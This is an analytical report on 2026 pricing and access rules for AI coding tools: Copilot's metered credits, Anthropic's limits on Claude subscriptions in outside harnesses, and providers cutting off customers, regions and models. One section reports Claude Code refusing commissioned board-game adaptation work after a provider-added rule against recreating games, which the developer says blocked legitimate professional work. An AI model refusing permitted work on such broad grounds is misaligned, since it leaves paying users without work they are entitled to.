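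A spokesperson confirmed that Uber has responded by limiting each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month for each coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The limits are separate, so an engineer who uses two tools can spend $3,000 a month. Willison calculated that this comes to $36,000 a year, or about 11% of the median pay package of Uber's software engineers in the United States. He considers the limit sensible and the overspending unsurprising, since Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before coding agents became so popular.

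Uber's limit is far above what most developers use. *A coding assistant now bills $13 a day per programmer* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation, which puts the average cost of Claude Code at about $13 per developer per active day and $150 to $250 a month. Nine in ten users stay below $30 a day. Until April, the documentation put the average at about $6 a day. Anthropic said it had updated the estimate to reflect real usage and had not changed its prices. The average comes from the company's own records, which are probably better evidence than anecdotes about individual bills, but it doesn't show the large differences between users. For example, teams of agents can use about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session. At $13 a day, the $19 of credits in a Copilot Business seat would last about a day and a half.

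Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) think the stories about Uber and Meta are overstated, and in *TokenBudgeting* they blame poor incentives at those companies. At many of the firms they interviewed, most employees used far less than their caps allowed. They also use spending data from customers of the company Ramp, where the median business spent $136 per employee a year on AI, while those at the 99th percentile spent almost $90,000. Huang and colleagues work for SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of AI revenue to investors, and their interviews are not a random sample. Still, such a wide spread would explain how a few companies can use up their AI budgets while most barely notice the cost.

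Their interviews also show how companies and their staff handle spending limits. At an aerospace and defence manufacturer, some heavy users used up their $250 monthly limit in four days. A cybersecurity company treats its limits as guidance, and a manager talks to anyone who exceeds them. One airline sets aside part of a project's expected revenue for tokens, which come out of the same budget as travel and contractors.

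Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, moved most customers to usage-based billing in 2025. Constantin (2026), in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond*, relays a report by The Information that an IT consulting firm had paid about $200,000 for 800 licences in the year to May 2026, and that Cursor then asked for roughly $1.5 million for the same usage. They settled on $250,000. The drug company Sanofi and the security company Druva both faced renewal prices about five times higher than the year before. These are a few customers' accounts, so they are weak evidence of what Cursor's customers pay on average. The consulting firm's final price, a sixth of the first offer, suggests that a large customer can bargain, an option that an individual on a standard plan doesn't have.

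### Cancellations, usage and cheaper models

Microsoft told investors in July that the number of Copilot Business and Enterprise seats had kept growing after the change and that Copilot revenue had risen more than 60% from the previous quarter. Metered billing applied only in the last month of that quarter, so it can't account for the whole increase. Chief executive Satya Nadella didn't say how many individual subscribers had left.

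Sign-up numbers would not show how customers responded to metering either. GitHub had already paused sign-ups for the paid individual plans when metering began, and ChangeRadar still listed the pause in late August. GitHub did not begin reopening the company plans to new customers paying by card or PayPal until September. The feedback that led GitHub to add credits is evidence that individual customers were dissatisfied, but there is no public count of cancellations. Sanofi's digital chief threatened to leave Cursor during a price dispute, saying he might not renew.

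Metering clearly did not stop the growth of agent work on GitHub. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Nadella said in October that credit consumption from GitHub's agentic features had more than doubled. If he was comparing the third quarter with the second, the figure means little, because credits existed for only one month of the second quarter and steady use would have tripled the total. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, provide better evidence. According to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, those generated by agents increased sixfold in six months. However, some of those agents belong to other companies, and the total could hide people who cut back.

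Huang and colleagues found some direct evidence of moves to cheaper models. A travel technology company with 800 engineers had changed its default from Claude Opus to the cheaper Sonnet, and the aerospace manufacturer had switched off Opus 4.8. Some workers drafted their ideas in Microsoft's unmetered office chatbot before spending tokens on Claude or Codex. These reports come from a few employers, and GitHub has not published the share of Copilot work done by each model before and after June.

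### Paying for what one uses

Under the old system, ten short questions and ten overnight agent sessions could use the same number of requests, so the person asking the questions helped pay for the person running the sessions. With credits, each task uses up an allowance in proportion to its tokens. A programmer can see that a task costs 36 cents with one model and $17 with another, which is a good reason to save the expensive model for hard problems. These figures are based on the API price rather than the cost of the computing.

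Under metering, light users still subsidize heavy users to some extent. Someone on the $10 plan who uses $3 of credits still pays $10, and companies pool their employees' credits, so light users' unused allowances go to heavier colleagues. Individual plans also still give a discount, which at full use rises from 33% on Pro to 44% on Pro+ and 50% on Max. These discounts are much smaller than the more than 97% that the $200 Claude and ChatGPT plans offered in June. GitHub also limits the amount it subsidizes, since a Max subscriber can use at most $100 of tokens beyond the fee before paying extra.

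The main objection is that customers cannot know their bill in advance. Rob Sanfilippo, an analyst quoted by Foley, says that credit use depends on factors that are hard to predict and govern, such as the number of tokens a task takes. For example, GitHub chooses the model for each automatic Copilot code review and does not disclose it. A review at the "Balanced" level typically costs between 25 cents and $5, plus a separate charge for the computers that run it. In late September GitHub made Balanced the default in place of "Lite". For customers who had not chosen a level, this raised the average cost of a review from about 25 cents to $1.50. For a ten-person team with 200 reviews a month, the cost would rise from $50 to $300, while the team's Business seats include $190 of credits for all its Copilot use.

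The price of a token can also change during a session. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, and few programmers know how long their prompt has become after an hour of agent work. The example session would cost 36 cents below that threshold and $1.78 above it. The typical request in the engineer's record was well above the threshold.

GitHub lets companies set a budget for each employee, and any customer can set extra spending to zero. A cap makes the bill predictable, but an agent may stop halfway through a task when it reaches the cap. Subscribers willing to pay more may also be refused, because GitHub can limit an individual's extra credits based on their usage and billing history. Microsoft has met similar worries about its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. After feedback from the companies that resell it, Microsoft twice delayed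 turning on metered billing by default for new small-business subscriptions, most recently to early 2027, as Millward reported in November.

Falling token prices may not lower bills. Angelo cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that running very capable models will cost AI companies 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. Gartner expects businesses to save less than that, because agents use far more tokens per task and providers will keep part of the saving.

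The cost falls hardest on people who pay for themselves. Nadella told investors that charging for consumption "opens up business-funded demand". Running the example session with Fable 5.2 on 20 working days would use $340 of tokens, which would cost an individual on the Max plan $240 a month, including the subscription and extra credits. An Uber engineer could run 88 such sessions before reaching the limit for one tool. With Luna, the same 20 sessions would cost about $7, well within the $10 plan's credits, so people without an employer to pay can still afford long agent work if a cheap model can do the job. GitHub also gives Copilot Pro free to verified teachers and maintainers of popular open source projects, and students get a free plan on which GitHub picks the model.

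## Anthropic's rules on using a Claude subscription with other companies' tools

A Claude subscription buys far more tokens per dollar than Copilot's credits do, but, with a few exceptions, only for use in Anthropic's own software. Programmers who prefer another company's harness, such as OpenCode, can connect it to Claude through the API and pay the API price. Anthropic revised the rules repeatedly during 2026 and withdrew one change on the day it was due to take effect.

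### From the January block to the October credits

OpenCode and similar tools used to let people sign in with their Claude accounts and use their subscription allowance. Anthropic began blocking this on January 9, 2026. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown*, a developer's account of the year's changes, lists Cline and RooCode among the other tools that stopped working for subscribers, and criticises Anthropic for giving no notice. The change did not affect customers who paid by the token with an API key. According to VentureBeat, Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, confirmed that the company had tightened its safeguards and acknowledged that it had banned some accounts by mistake and was reversing the bans.

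Anthropic put the rule in writing in mid-February, when it revised its terms to limit sign-in with a Free, Pro or Max account to Claude Code and Claude.ai. *A Claude Code Subscription Is Not a Developer Credential* (2026) concludes that a subscriber buys the use of two products, not a login that works in any program. Anthropic was less clear at the time. According to Engineer's Codex, the new documentation caused an uproar among developers, and Anthropic then said nothing was changing. On March 19, OpenCode removed its Claude sign-in after legal demands from Anthropic. On GitHub, 540 people gave that change a thumbs-down and 18 gave it a thumbs-up.

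In early April Anthropic emailed subscribers that, from April 4, their subscription limits would no longer cover outside harnesses, starting with OpenClaw, an open source agent that can run day and night without supervision. firloop posted the full email in *Tell HN*. Subscribers could still use these tools with a Claude login if they turned on "extra usage", a pay-as-you-go charge on top of the subscription. Anthropic offered refunds, discounts of up to 30% on prepaid bundles, and a one-time credit. Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* lists the credit as $20 for Pro, $100 and $200 for the two Max plans, and $200 for Team. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) described a weekend scramble among users.

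Anthropic's own toolkit was exempt. The Claude Agent SDK lets programmers build agents on top of Claude Code, and the command `claude -p` runs Claude Code on a single instruction, which is useful in scripts. BestHub's *Anthropic Blocks OpenClaw Access to Claude Subscriptions* reports that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, confirmed that both could still draw on subscription limits. An outside tool could therefore keep the discount only if it built on Anthropic's harness instead of replacing it.

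On May 13, Anthropic announced a different arrangement, to start on June 15. Each plan would include a monthly credit, equal to the subscription price, for the Agent SDK, `claude -p` and outside agents. VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* called it a major reversal with a big catch. The change would have helped OpenClaw users, who would get some tokens for the fee they already paid, but hurt people who ran Claude Code inside another company's editor. Zed, which makes such an editor, warned its users that this work would draw on the credit instead of their plan's limits. Theo Browne, a developer, estimated that the change would raise the effective price of automated use 25-fold.

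On June 15, Anthropic announced that the credit was live, then suspended the change about two hours later, according to 字母榜's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The Agent SDK, `claude -p` and the outside apps that sign in through the SDK kept using plan limits. Anthropic also promised advance notice of any future change, according to Digital Applied (2026). The suspension did not restore the discount for tools with their own harness. In July, Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) quoted the warning that appears when someone signs in to Pi, another coding agent, with a Claude account: Anthropic charges for the work by the token, separately from the plan.

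On October 7, Anthropic added monthly API credits to the Max and Team plans. Unlike the May plan, this change did not affect the existing limits. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirms that use of the SDK and `claude -p` still counts toward those limits when users are signed in with their plan.

### What a subscriber may do now

Anthropic now calls extra usage "usage credits". It prefers that outside software connect through an API key, according to its *Log in to your Claude account*. At its discretion, it may also let paying subscribers who have turned on usage credits sign in to certain outside tools, which it does not name. It reserves the right to charge this use to usage credits, which cost the same as the API, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*.

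| What the subscriber does | What pays for the tokens |
|---|---|
| Works in Claude Code or another Anthropic app | The plan's limits |
| Runs their own scripts with the Agent SDK or `claude -p`, signed in with the plan | The plan's limits |
| Signs in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code that another company hosts | The plan's limits |
| Connects another company's harness with an API key | Monthly API credits on eligible plans, then purchased API credits |
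| Signs in to another company's harness with a Claude account, where Anthropic allows it | Usage credits, if Anthropic chooses to charge them |

The rules for companies that build tools are stricter. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* prohibits them from offering sign-in with a Claude account in their own applications or routing users' requests through those users' plans. They may run Claude Code inside a product if they leave the program unmodified and do not resell usage. A competing code editor can therefore host Claude Code for a subscriber at no extra charge, but it cannot let the subscriber use the same plan with the editor's own harness.

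### What the monthly credits cover

On October 30 Anthropic renamed Max 5x to Max and Max 20x to Ultra, and EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported that prices and weekly limits stayed the same. The table uses the new names. The credit amounts come from Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*, and the Team prices come from Anthropic's description of that plan.

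| Plan | Monthly fee | Monthly API credit |
|---|---|---|
| Free, Pro, Enterprise | Varies | None |
| Max | $100 | $100 |
| Ultra | $200 | $200 |
| Team, standard seat | $25, or $20 with annual billing | $20 |
| Team, premium seat | $125, or $100 with annual billing | $100 |

A team's credits go into one shared pool of at most $500. Three standard and two premium seats add $260 in credits a month, which is what those seats cost with annual billing. Five premium seats or 25 standard seats reach the cap. A team of 150, the largest the plan allows, would have $3.33 in credits per person.

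The credits pay for any available Claude model through Anthropic's API, so they work in any outside tool that accepts an API key, but not when someone signs in to the tool with a Claude account. They also do not pay for interactive work in Claude Code, for usage credits, or for Claude on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Unused credits expire at the end of each billing cycle. When the credits run out, requests stop unless the customer has bought more, and Anthropic does not charge the excess to the plan.

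新智元's *Claude突然白送500刀* (2026), a Chinese report whose title promises a free $500, says that Anthropic has formally connected its subscriptions with the API. The report describes the restrictions correctly, but this statement makes it sound as if Anthropic has fully opened subscriptions to outside tools. The large discount still applies only in Claude Code. The $200 plan's new credit is worth about 8% of the Fable usage that the plan allowed, according to Parekh's October figures.

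According to the report, $100 buys five million output tokens from Opus 5.5, at $20 per million. A coding agent would get far fewer for $100, because most of its bill is for input tokens. At the prices in the Copilot example, a $100 credit pays for five long agent sessions with Fable 5.2, or 19 with Sonnet 5.5.

### How a free harness can cost $1,100 a month more

OpenCode is free to download, but a Max subscriber who moves all their work to it from Claude Code, and keeps using Claude, pays more once the work exceeds the monthly credit. If the work would cost *A* at API prices and the credit is *C*, the extra cost is *A* − *C*. The table shows this for the $100 plan. The first two rows assume one of the Copilot example sessions on each of 20 working days, and the last uses Willison's 30 days of Claude Code from the spring, at the prices he paid then.

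| One month's use | API price | In Claude Code | In OpenCode, keeping the plan for its credit | Extra cost of OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Sonnet 5.5 session every working day | $104 | $100 | $104 | $4 |
| A Fable 5.2 session every working day | $340 | $100 | $340 | $240 |
| Willison's 30 days | $1,200 | $100 | $1,200 | $1,100 |

Cancelling the plan and paying for everything through the API would cost the amount shown in the OpenCode column. OpenCode is already free, so it cannot compete by lowering its price. For Willison, it would have to do the same work with a twelfth of the tokens to match the price of Claude Code.

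In January, OpenCode's makers launched their own subscription, OpenCode Black, at $200 a month. VentureBeat reported that it sent requests through an API gateway for businesses. A reseller that pays the full API price breaks even when a $200 subscriber uses $200 of tokens. Anthropic pays only the cost of serving the tokens. If that cost is a quarter of the API price, as SemiAnalysis assumed, Anthropic breaks even when the subscriber uses tokens worth $800 at API prices. To offer the same allowance as Anthropic, the reseller would need a large bulk discount or many subscribers who hardly use the service.

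The discount requires using Anthropic's servers as well as its software. Other companies' clouds also run Claude, but Invidious Musings points out that they sell it only at API prices. During an outage at Anthropic, a subscriber who wants to keep working has to pay the API price elsewhere or use a different model.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics' replies

In the April email, Anthropic gave capacity as the reason, saying that outside harnesses put "an outsized strain on our systems" and that it wanted to give priority to customers of its own products. 字母榜 cites an estimate that more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw were running at the time. Anthropic's computing capacity was scarce, as its short-term purchases in the third quarter later confirmed.

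Commenters under firloop's post argued over whether this justified the rule. One pointed out that every plan already has a five-hour and a weekly limit, so Anthropic could protect its capacity by lowering them. Another replied that the fee is low only because most people use a small part of their limit, which he guessed was about 15%. An OpenClaw user, he said, might use six to eight times as much as a typical person. His argument fits the plans' break-even arithmetic. Lower limits for everyone would also interrupt ordinary users on their busiest days. A third commenter suggested making round-the-clock use count more heavily towards the limit, whichever tool the subscriber used. That would deal with the heavy load without favouring Anthropic's own harness.

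Cherny told critics that Anthropic had tuned its subscriptions for particular patterns of use that outside tools did not follow, and that the number of tokens was not the issue. This is plausible, because two tools that send the same amount of text can require very different amounts of computing if one makes poor use of caching. Anthropic's email included no figures showing how much more an OpenClaw token cost to serve than a Claude Code token.

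The exemption for the Agent SDK and `claude -p` makes the capacity argument harder to accept in full. Subscribers can use both to run automated work all night on their plan's limits, and one of firloop's commenters said he regularly used up his Max limits with Claude Code's loop command. Anthropic planned to move this work onto a separate credit in June, then dropped the plan. It has since allowed heavy automation in its own software on terms it refuses to other companies' harnesses.

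In January, Shihipar gave another reason, saying that outside harnesses caused bugs that Anthropic could not diagnose and that users blamed on the model. But the same bugs can occur when somebody connects OpenCode with an API key, which Anthropic allows and even recommends. The difficulty of diagnosing bugs may explain why Anthropic prefers its own harness, but not why using an outside one should cost more. Invidious Musings also questions the quality of the official product, which had about 9,100 open issues on GitHub in July, and argues that protecting it gives Anthropic an excuse to fall behind better harnesses.

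Critics see a commercial motive. BestHub describes some who noted that Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for work outside programming, competes directly with OpenClaw. OpenClaw's creator said the timing was no coincidence, according to TechDefused's *Anthropic cuts off Claude Code subscribers from third-party AI agents*. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the January block "very customer hostile". Others thought Anthropic had been lenient, since it could have closed accounts or billed users at API prices. Cost and competition are hard to separate, because Anthropic loses money on heavy subscribers and has more reason to accept the loss when it also wins users for its own harness.

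### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI took the opposite approach. In January, OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, announced he was working with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their plans inside OpenCode. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* dates the official partnership to about February and says it also covered OpenHands and RooCode. When Anthropic moved OpenClaw to separate billing in April, OpenAI employee Thibault Sottiaux publicly endorsed using Codex subscriptions with outside harnesses. Virtual Uncle, which reported the endorsement, cautioned that this applied "for now".

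The policy was expensive for OpenAI if it attracted OpenClaw's heaviest users, but OpenAI also had more to gain because many programmers already preferred Claude Code. Supporting OpenCode let OpenAI reach people who were annoyed with Anthropic and already had a harness they liked.

Google's approach was closer to Anthropic's. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* reports that between February 12 and 14, Google restricted the accounts of subscribers to its most expensive AI plan who had connected OpenClaw through their Google login, again without warning. Anthropic's April rule was milder in that it gave notice, though less than a day in some cases, and left people a paid way to continue.

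In competition law, tying means supplying one product on condition that the buyer also takes another. A discount that applies only to the pair can have much the same effect. Whether either harms competition depends largely on how much power the seller has over the product that buyers mainly want. OpenCode can still reach flat-rate customers as long as OpenAI offers a strong coding model on a subscription that works in outside harnesses. If OpenAI adopted Anthropic's rule, independent companies' harnesses would have to rely on customers who pay API prices or use open-weight models.

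### What keeps programmers from switching

The price tie matters most to individuals who use Claude heavily and want it in a different harness. It has little effect on light users with a Max plan, whose work in other harnesses may fit within the October credit, or on large companies, which mostly pay API prices whichever harness they use. Pro subscribers get no credit, so they pay API prices for all such work. The tie also matters much less to people willing to switch both model and harness, because a ChatGPT plan offers a large discount too. The programmer George Hotz predicted in January that the block would drive people to other model providers instead of back to Claude Code.

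Settings and habits are easier to leave behind. A programmer can copy and adapt an agent's written instructions, though learning a new tool's commands takes time. Some people care enough about the harness to keep it when they change the model. The Information's *Developers Find Ways to Use Claude Code Without Anthropic Models* reports that developers have run Claude Code with cheaper models from other companies, including OpenAI, to save money. For these developers, Claude's price mattered more than the advantage of a model and harness tuned to each other. Invidious Musings describes the reverse case, in which a user would take OpenCode's interface "any day" but could not use a Claude subscription there.

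Stored history matters less in programming than in many other uses of AI, because the main results are files on the programmer's own disk. But Claude's apps also keep memories and projects, which a person who switches to another service would have to rebuild. Anthropic does not refund prepaid usage credits when a customer cancels, and the customer cannot spend them without an active paid plan. Credits bought on or after December 7, 2026 also generally expire after 12 months.

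Teams have more to replace. They may have built Claude into automatic tests, code reviews and scheduled jobs, and they would have to check that all of these still work with a new model. *Anthropic's Third-Party Claude Crackdown* says that every team its author talks to now uses at least two model providers. That reflects only one developer's contacts, but keeping a second provider ready is a sensible response to a rule that can change overnight, and it makes a later switch easier. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* reported that OpenAI offered new business customers two months of free Codex use in May, when Anthropic announced its separate credit.

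It is much less clear how many people switched. Axios found users on X who said they were moving to Codex, but angry replies are poor evidence of what people later did, and people who stayed had less reason to post. Megalaa and colleagues observed a surge in Codex use, but Anthropic's revenue was rising so fast in 2026 that any losses were small compared with its growth. However, most of that revenue came from customers who pay by usage, so a fairly large loss of subscribers would not be visible in the total.

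The companies' behaviour suggests that subscribers can leave. In late October, OpenAI doubled the allowances on its $100, $200 and $500 plans, reversing September's cut to the $200 plan. A day later, Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified Ultra subscribers. 智东西's *Claude官宣取消5小时限额！ChatGPT负责人：最好宣布28天重置期* (2026) interprets Anthropic's move as an effort to win and keep users as competition grew. Both companies gave away computing they could otherwise have sold, which would make little sense if subscribers had nowhere else to go.

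## Providers' decisions about who may use a model and what they may build

Paying the full price does not guarantee access to a closed model. The provider can refuse a customer, choose which companies may pass the model on to others, forbid particular uses, or withdraw the model. Anthropic or OpenAI did each of these things between June 2025 and November 2026. The people affected got at most five weeks' notice, and some got none.

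### Windsurf loses Claude

Windsurf makes a code editor with built-in AI and used to buy access to Claude directly from Anthropic for its users. On June 3, 2025, its chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was ending nearly all of this access. Blumberg (2025) reports in *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf’s Access to Claude Models* that Anthropic gave less than five days' notice.

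Windsurf wanted to pay for all the capacity it needed, but Anthropic said it was giving priority to "sustainable partnerships", according to the news digest *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*. The press had reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed that these reports were the main reason Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" and that computing capacity was also short. Techzine pointed out in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) that nobody had confirmed the takeover, so Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew. OpenAI never completed the purchase.

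Windsurf soon found other computing providers for the older Claude models but still had no direct access to Claude 4. Cursor, GitHub Copilot and the coding agent Devin seemed to have had it from launch day, according to The American Bazaar. Windsurf's users could reach Claude Sonnet 4 by entering their own API key, which meant a second bill. People on the free plan or a trial had to use their own key for the older models too, and Neowin's *Anthropic cuts off Windsurf's Claude 3.x access* called this a big barrier to entry. Windsurf published no figure for its losses, but the damage was probably greatest among new users, who could get Claude in a rival editor without any setup.

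The terms of Windsurf's contract are not public. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its current standard contract for API customers, generally provides for more notice than Windsurf got, but with broad exceptions.

| What Anthropic does | Notice under its current terms |
|---|---|
| Ends the contract without giving a reason | 30 days |
| Ends it for a serious breach | 30 days, in which the customer can put the breach right |
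| Changes its published prices | At most 30 days |
| Changes the terms | 30 days, or none if the law has changed |
| Ends the contract because it reasonably believes the law forbids the service | None beyond the message itself |
| Suspends access over a breach of the rules on use, an attack, a legal ban or a material rise in its costs | None required, but Anthropic must make reasonable efforts to inform the customer |

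A customer who loses access can claim little compensation. Suppose a company pays Anthropic $60,000 a year and loses $400,000 of sales when its product stops working. If Anthropic suspended its access on one of the listed grounds, the company would recover nothing. If Anthropic broke the contract, the company could recover at most $60,000, and it could not claim for lost profits or the cost of a substitute service.

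### Companies in, or controlled from, unsupported regions

Anthropic publishes a list of the countries where people may use Claude, which excludes Russia and China. Firms from excluded countries had been using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere, so in September 2025 the company extended the restriction to organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in an unsupported region. Anthropic argued in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that such firms may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, wherever they operate. The announcement set out no transition period.

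Anthropic restated the rule in its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), published on October 8 and effective November 12. Russian media then reported a new ban, but Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the November list of supported countries with the one from May and found them identical. The five weeks' notice therefore applied to a clarification, and most of the companies concerned had already lost the right to use Claude.

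Under these rules, a Singapore company may not use Claude if an owner in Shanghai holds 60% of it, but it may if that owner holds 30% and doesn't control the company in some other way. An engineer who works for a Moscow company from an office in Lisbon may not use Claude either, because the restriction also covers a barred company's employees abroad.

Nationality seems to have played some part in exclusions, though it is not among the grounds Meduza lists. In October, Meduza reported complaints from users who said Anthropic had banned them after an identity check showed a Russian passport. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) found that some holders of Chinese passports reported losing their accounts, while others said they could still use Claude. These reports come from the users themselves, and other signs that a user was in an excluded country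 may have prompted the checks. In June, Anthropic had given a month's notice of privacy terms that let it ask consumers to confirm their age or identity, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Privacy Policy Adds Age and Identity Verification Language for Claude Users* (2026). A separate contract requires business customers to help Anthropic verify who they are and how they use the service.

A barred company can look for another closed provider whose rules allow it, or move to an open-weight model, but it has to rebuild and retest whatever depended on Claude. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

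### OpenAI's approval of routers and gateways

Many programmers reach a model through an intermediary. A router forwards each request to one of many companies' models, while a gateway sits between a company's programs and the models they call and can manage keys, budgets and records. On October 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that such services would need its review and approval from November 20. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explains that an app that only uses a model for its own features does not need this approval. Approved intermediaries must apply safeguards that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse, and coordinate enforcement so that a user banned by one service cannot simply switch to another.

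OpenAI's stated reason is consistency. Some of a model's safeguards come from training and stay with the model wherever it runs, but others, such as monitoring and investigation, depend on the systems around it. DoNews' *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a Chinese report, explains that when a thousand people send requests through one intermediary's key, OpenAI sees a single customer. If one of them misuses the model, OpenAI can act only against the key, which cuts off the other 999. An intermediary can now attach an identifier to each user's requests, which lets OpenAI tell users apart without learning their names.

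Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), another publication of the same report, adds a commercial reason. Some Chinese intermediaries sell access from pools of accounts at 5% to 30% of the official price, which takes revenue from OpenAI. Their customers also may not get what they pay for. An audit cited in the report found that intermediaries' versions of a model scored up to 47% lower than the official one, and that almost 46% of tests could not confirm the model's identity.

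The change is hardest on services built around anonymity, such as b.ai, which lets people sign in with a blockchain account and pay anonymously. The cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun founded b.ai less than six months earlier, and it has more than two million users. Huxiu expects that b.ai will have to redesign much of its service or give up OpenAI's models. The company had 30 days to choose.

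A programmer who uses an unapproved router can usually open an account with OpenAI directly. This may take an hour, but the programmer loses the convenience of one bill and one connection for many makers' models. Small intermediaries have a harder problem because they may not earn enough to investigate misuse. If a router keeps 5% of the $100,000 a month its customers spend on GPT models, its $5,000 share would barely pay for one person to do that work, while a router with a hundred times the traffic could afford a department. Huxiu therefore thinks approval may protect large, compliant firms such as OpenRouter from new competitors.

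Anthropic's terms prohibit resale without its approval. In October it began letting platforms identify the end customer behind each request, so that it can ban that customer instead of the whole platform, according to the *Claude Platform release notes*.

### Contracts against competing products

Anthropic's API customers own the text and code that Claude produces for them, but under the commercial terms they may not use the service "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without Anthropic's express approval.

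The clause about training is aimed at distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. At Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, a million answers of 1,000 tokens each cost $20,000, plus the cost of the questions, while developing a leading model costs billions. Training on answers transfers only part of what the original model can do, but it saves the imitator a good deal of research. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a September 30, 2026, post about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign.

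OpenAI tightened its terms in October. DoNews reports that they now forbid using its models or their output to prepare, select or supply training data for models that would replace or compete with its own. The ban also covers scoring and ranking. A company could therefore be in breach if it used GPT to grade the answers of a small open-weight model it was training to replace GPT in customer service. It would instead have to pay people to do the grading or use a model whose maker permits it, which makes switching away from GPT more expensive.

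The range of products that count as "competing" also grows as Anthropic expands. Anthropic began with a model and a chatbot, then added a coding agent and an agent for office work. A start-up's product may not compete with Anthropic's when the start-up signs the contract, but may do so a year later. Anthropic evidently tolerates or approves many competing products, since Copilot and Cursor both offer Claude and compete with Claude Code. Their access to Claude depends on Anthropic's continued consent, as Windsurf's did.

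### Claude Code's refusals to recreate games

In late October 2026, game developers began to report that Claude Code was refusing their work. One of them runs Conflict Simulations LLC, which turns board wargames into custom digital editions for customers who already have the board game. According to this developer's account in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026), Claude Code began receiving an instruction from Anthropic's servers around October 27 and then refused the work, citing a rule against reproducing games. Anthropic had not announced the rule or included it in its list of changes to Claude Code.

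After the complaints, Addy Osmani, an Anthropic employee, said the company had added two sentences to the general instructions that Claude Code sends to Opus 5.5, to steer the model away from recreating someone else's specific game. The addition was meant to prevent infringement, which Anthropic's usage policy forbids, and was not supposed to affect work on original games. Anthropic was still adjusting the wording, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*.

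The developer objected that a rule about games in general "cannot tell the difference between piracy and commissioned professional work". Another commenter countered that a digital edition is just one more unofficial copy if the rights holders did not commission it. Both have a point. Owning a boxed game does not give the clients its copyright, but copyright usually protects only the text and artwork that express a game's rules, not the rules themselves. Whether a digital version infringes depends on details that two sentences of instructions can hardly cover.

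The instruction also took effect inconsistently. By the developer's account, Claude kept doing the work after the instruction had reportedly arrived, and began refusing only when the developer asked it to check whether the rule affected the projects. Anthropic's support bot replied that the policy applied to all customers without exception. Staff later took over the support tickets, and the developer filed an appeal. Until an appeal succeeds, a small studio in this position can move the work to another company's model or write the code by hand, and either takes extra time on jobs that clients have already ordered.

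The developer asked for a way to verify professionals, which Anthropic has in other fields. Security and life-science researchers can apply for adjusted safeguards through its programmes, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an automated summary of the policy.

### Models withheld, suspended and retired

Providers sometimes release a model only to selected customers. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding security flaws, only to its partners in a project called Glasswing, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In June OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group at the US government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Withholding a model doesn't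 break existing software, because nobody outside the chosen group has built on it, but it puts companies at a disadvantage if their competitors are in the group.

Withdrawing a model after release is more disruptive. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to the public, the US government ordered it to bar foreigners from both. *Anthropic told to shut down flagship AI models for foreign users* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. An API request doesn't prove its sender's nationality, so a provider can be sure of excluding every foreigner immediately only by excluding everyone. According to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic switched both models off worldwide and called the order disproportionate.

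Customers had a few hours' notice at most. By the evening of the day the order came, The Information was reporting that Anthropic had suspended their access. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order. In the meantime, customers could go back to an older Claude model, since the order named only the two new ones. Fable had been out for three days, so few can have had finished products that relied on it. The same interruption a year after a model's release would have been far more expensive, because more products would have relied on the model.

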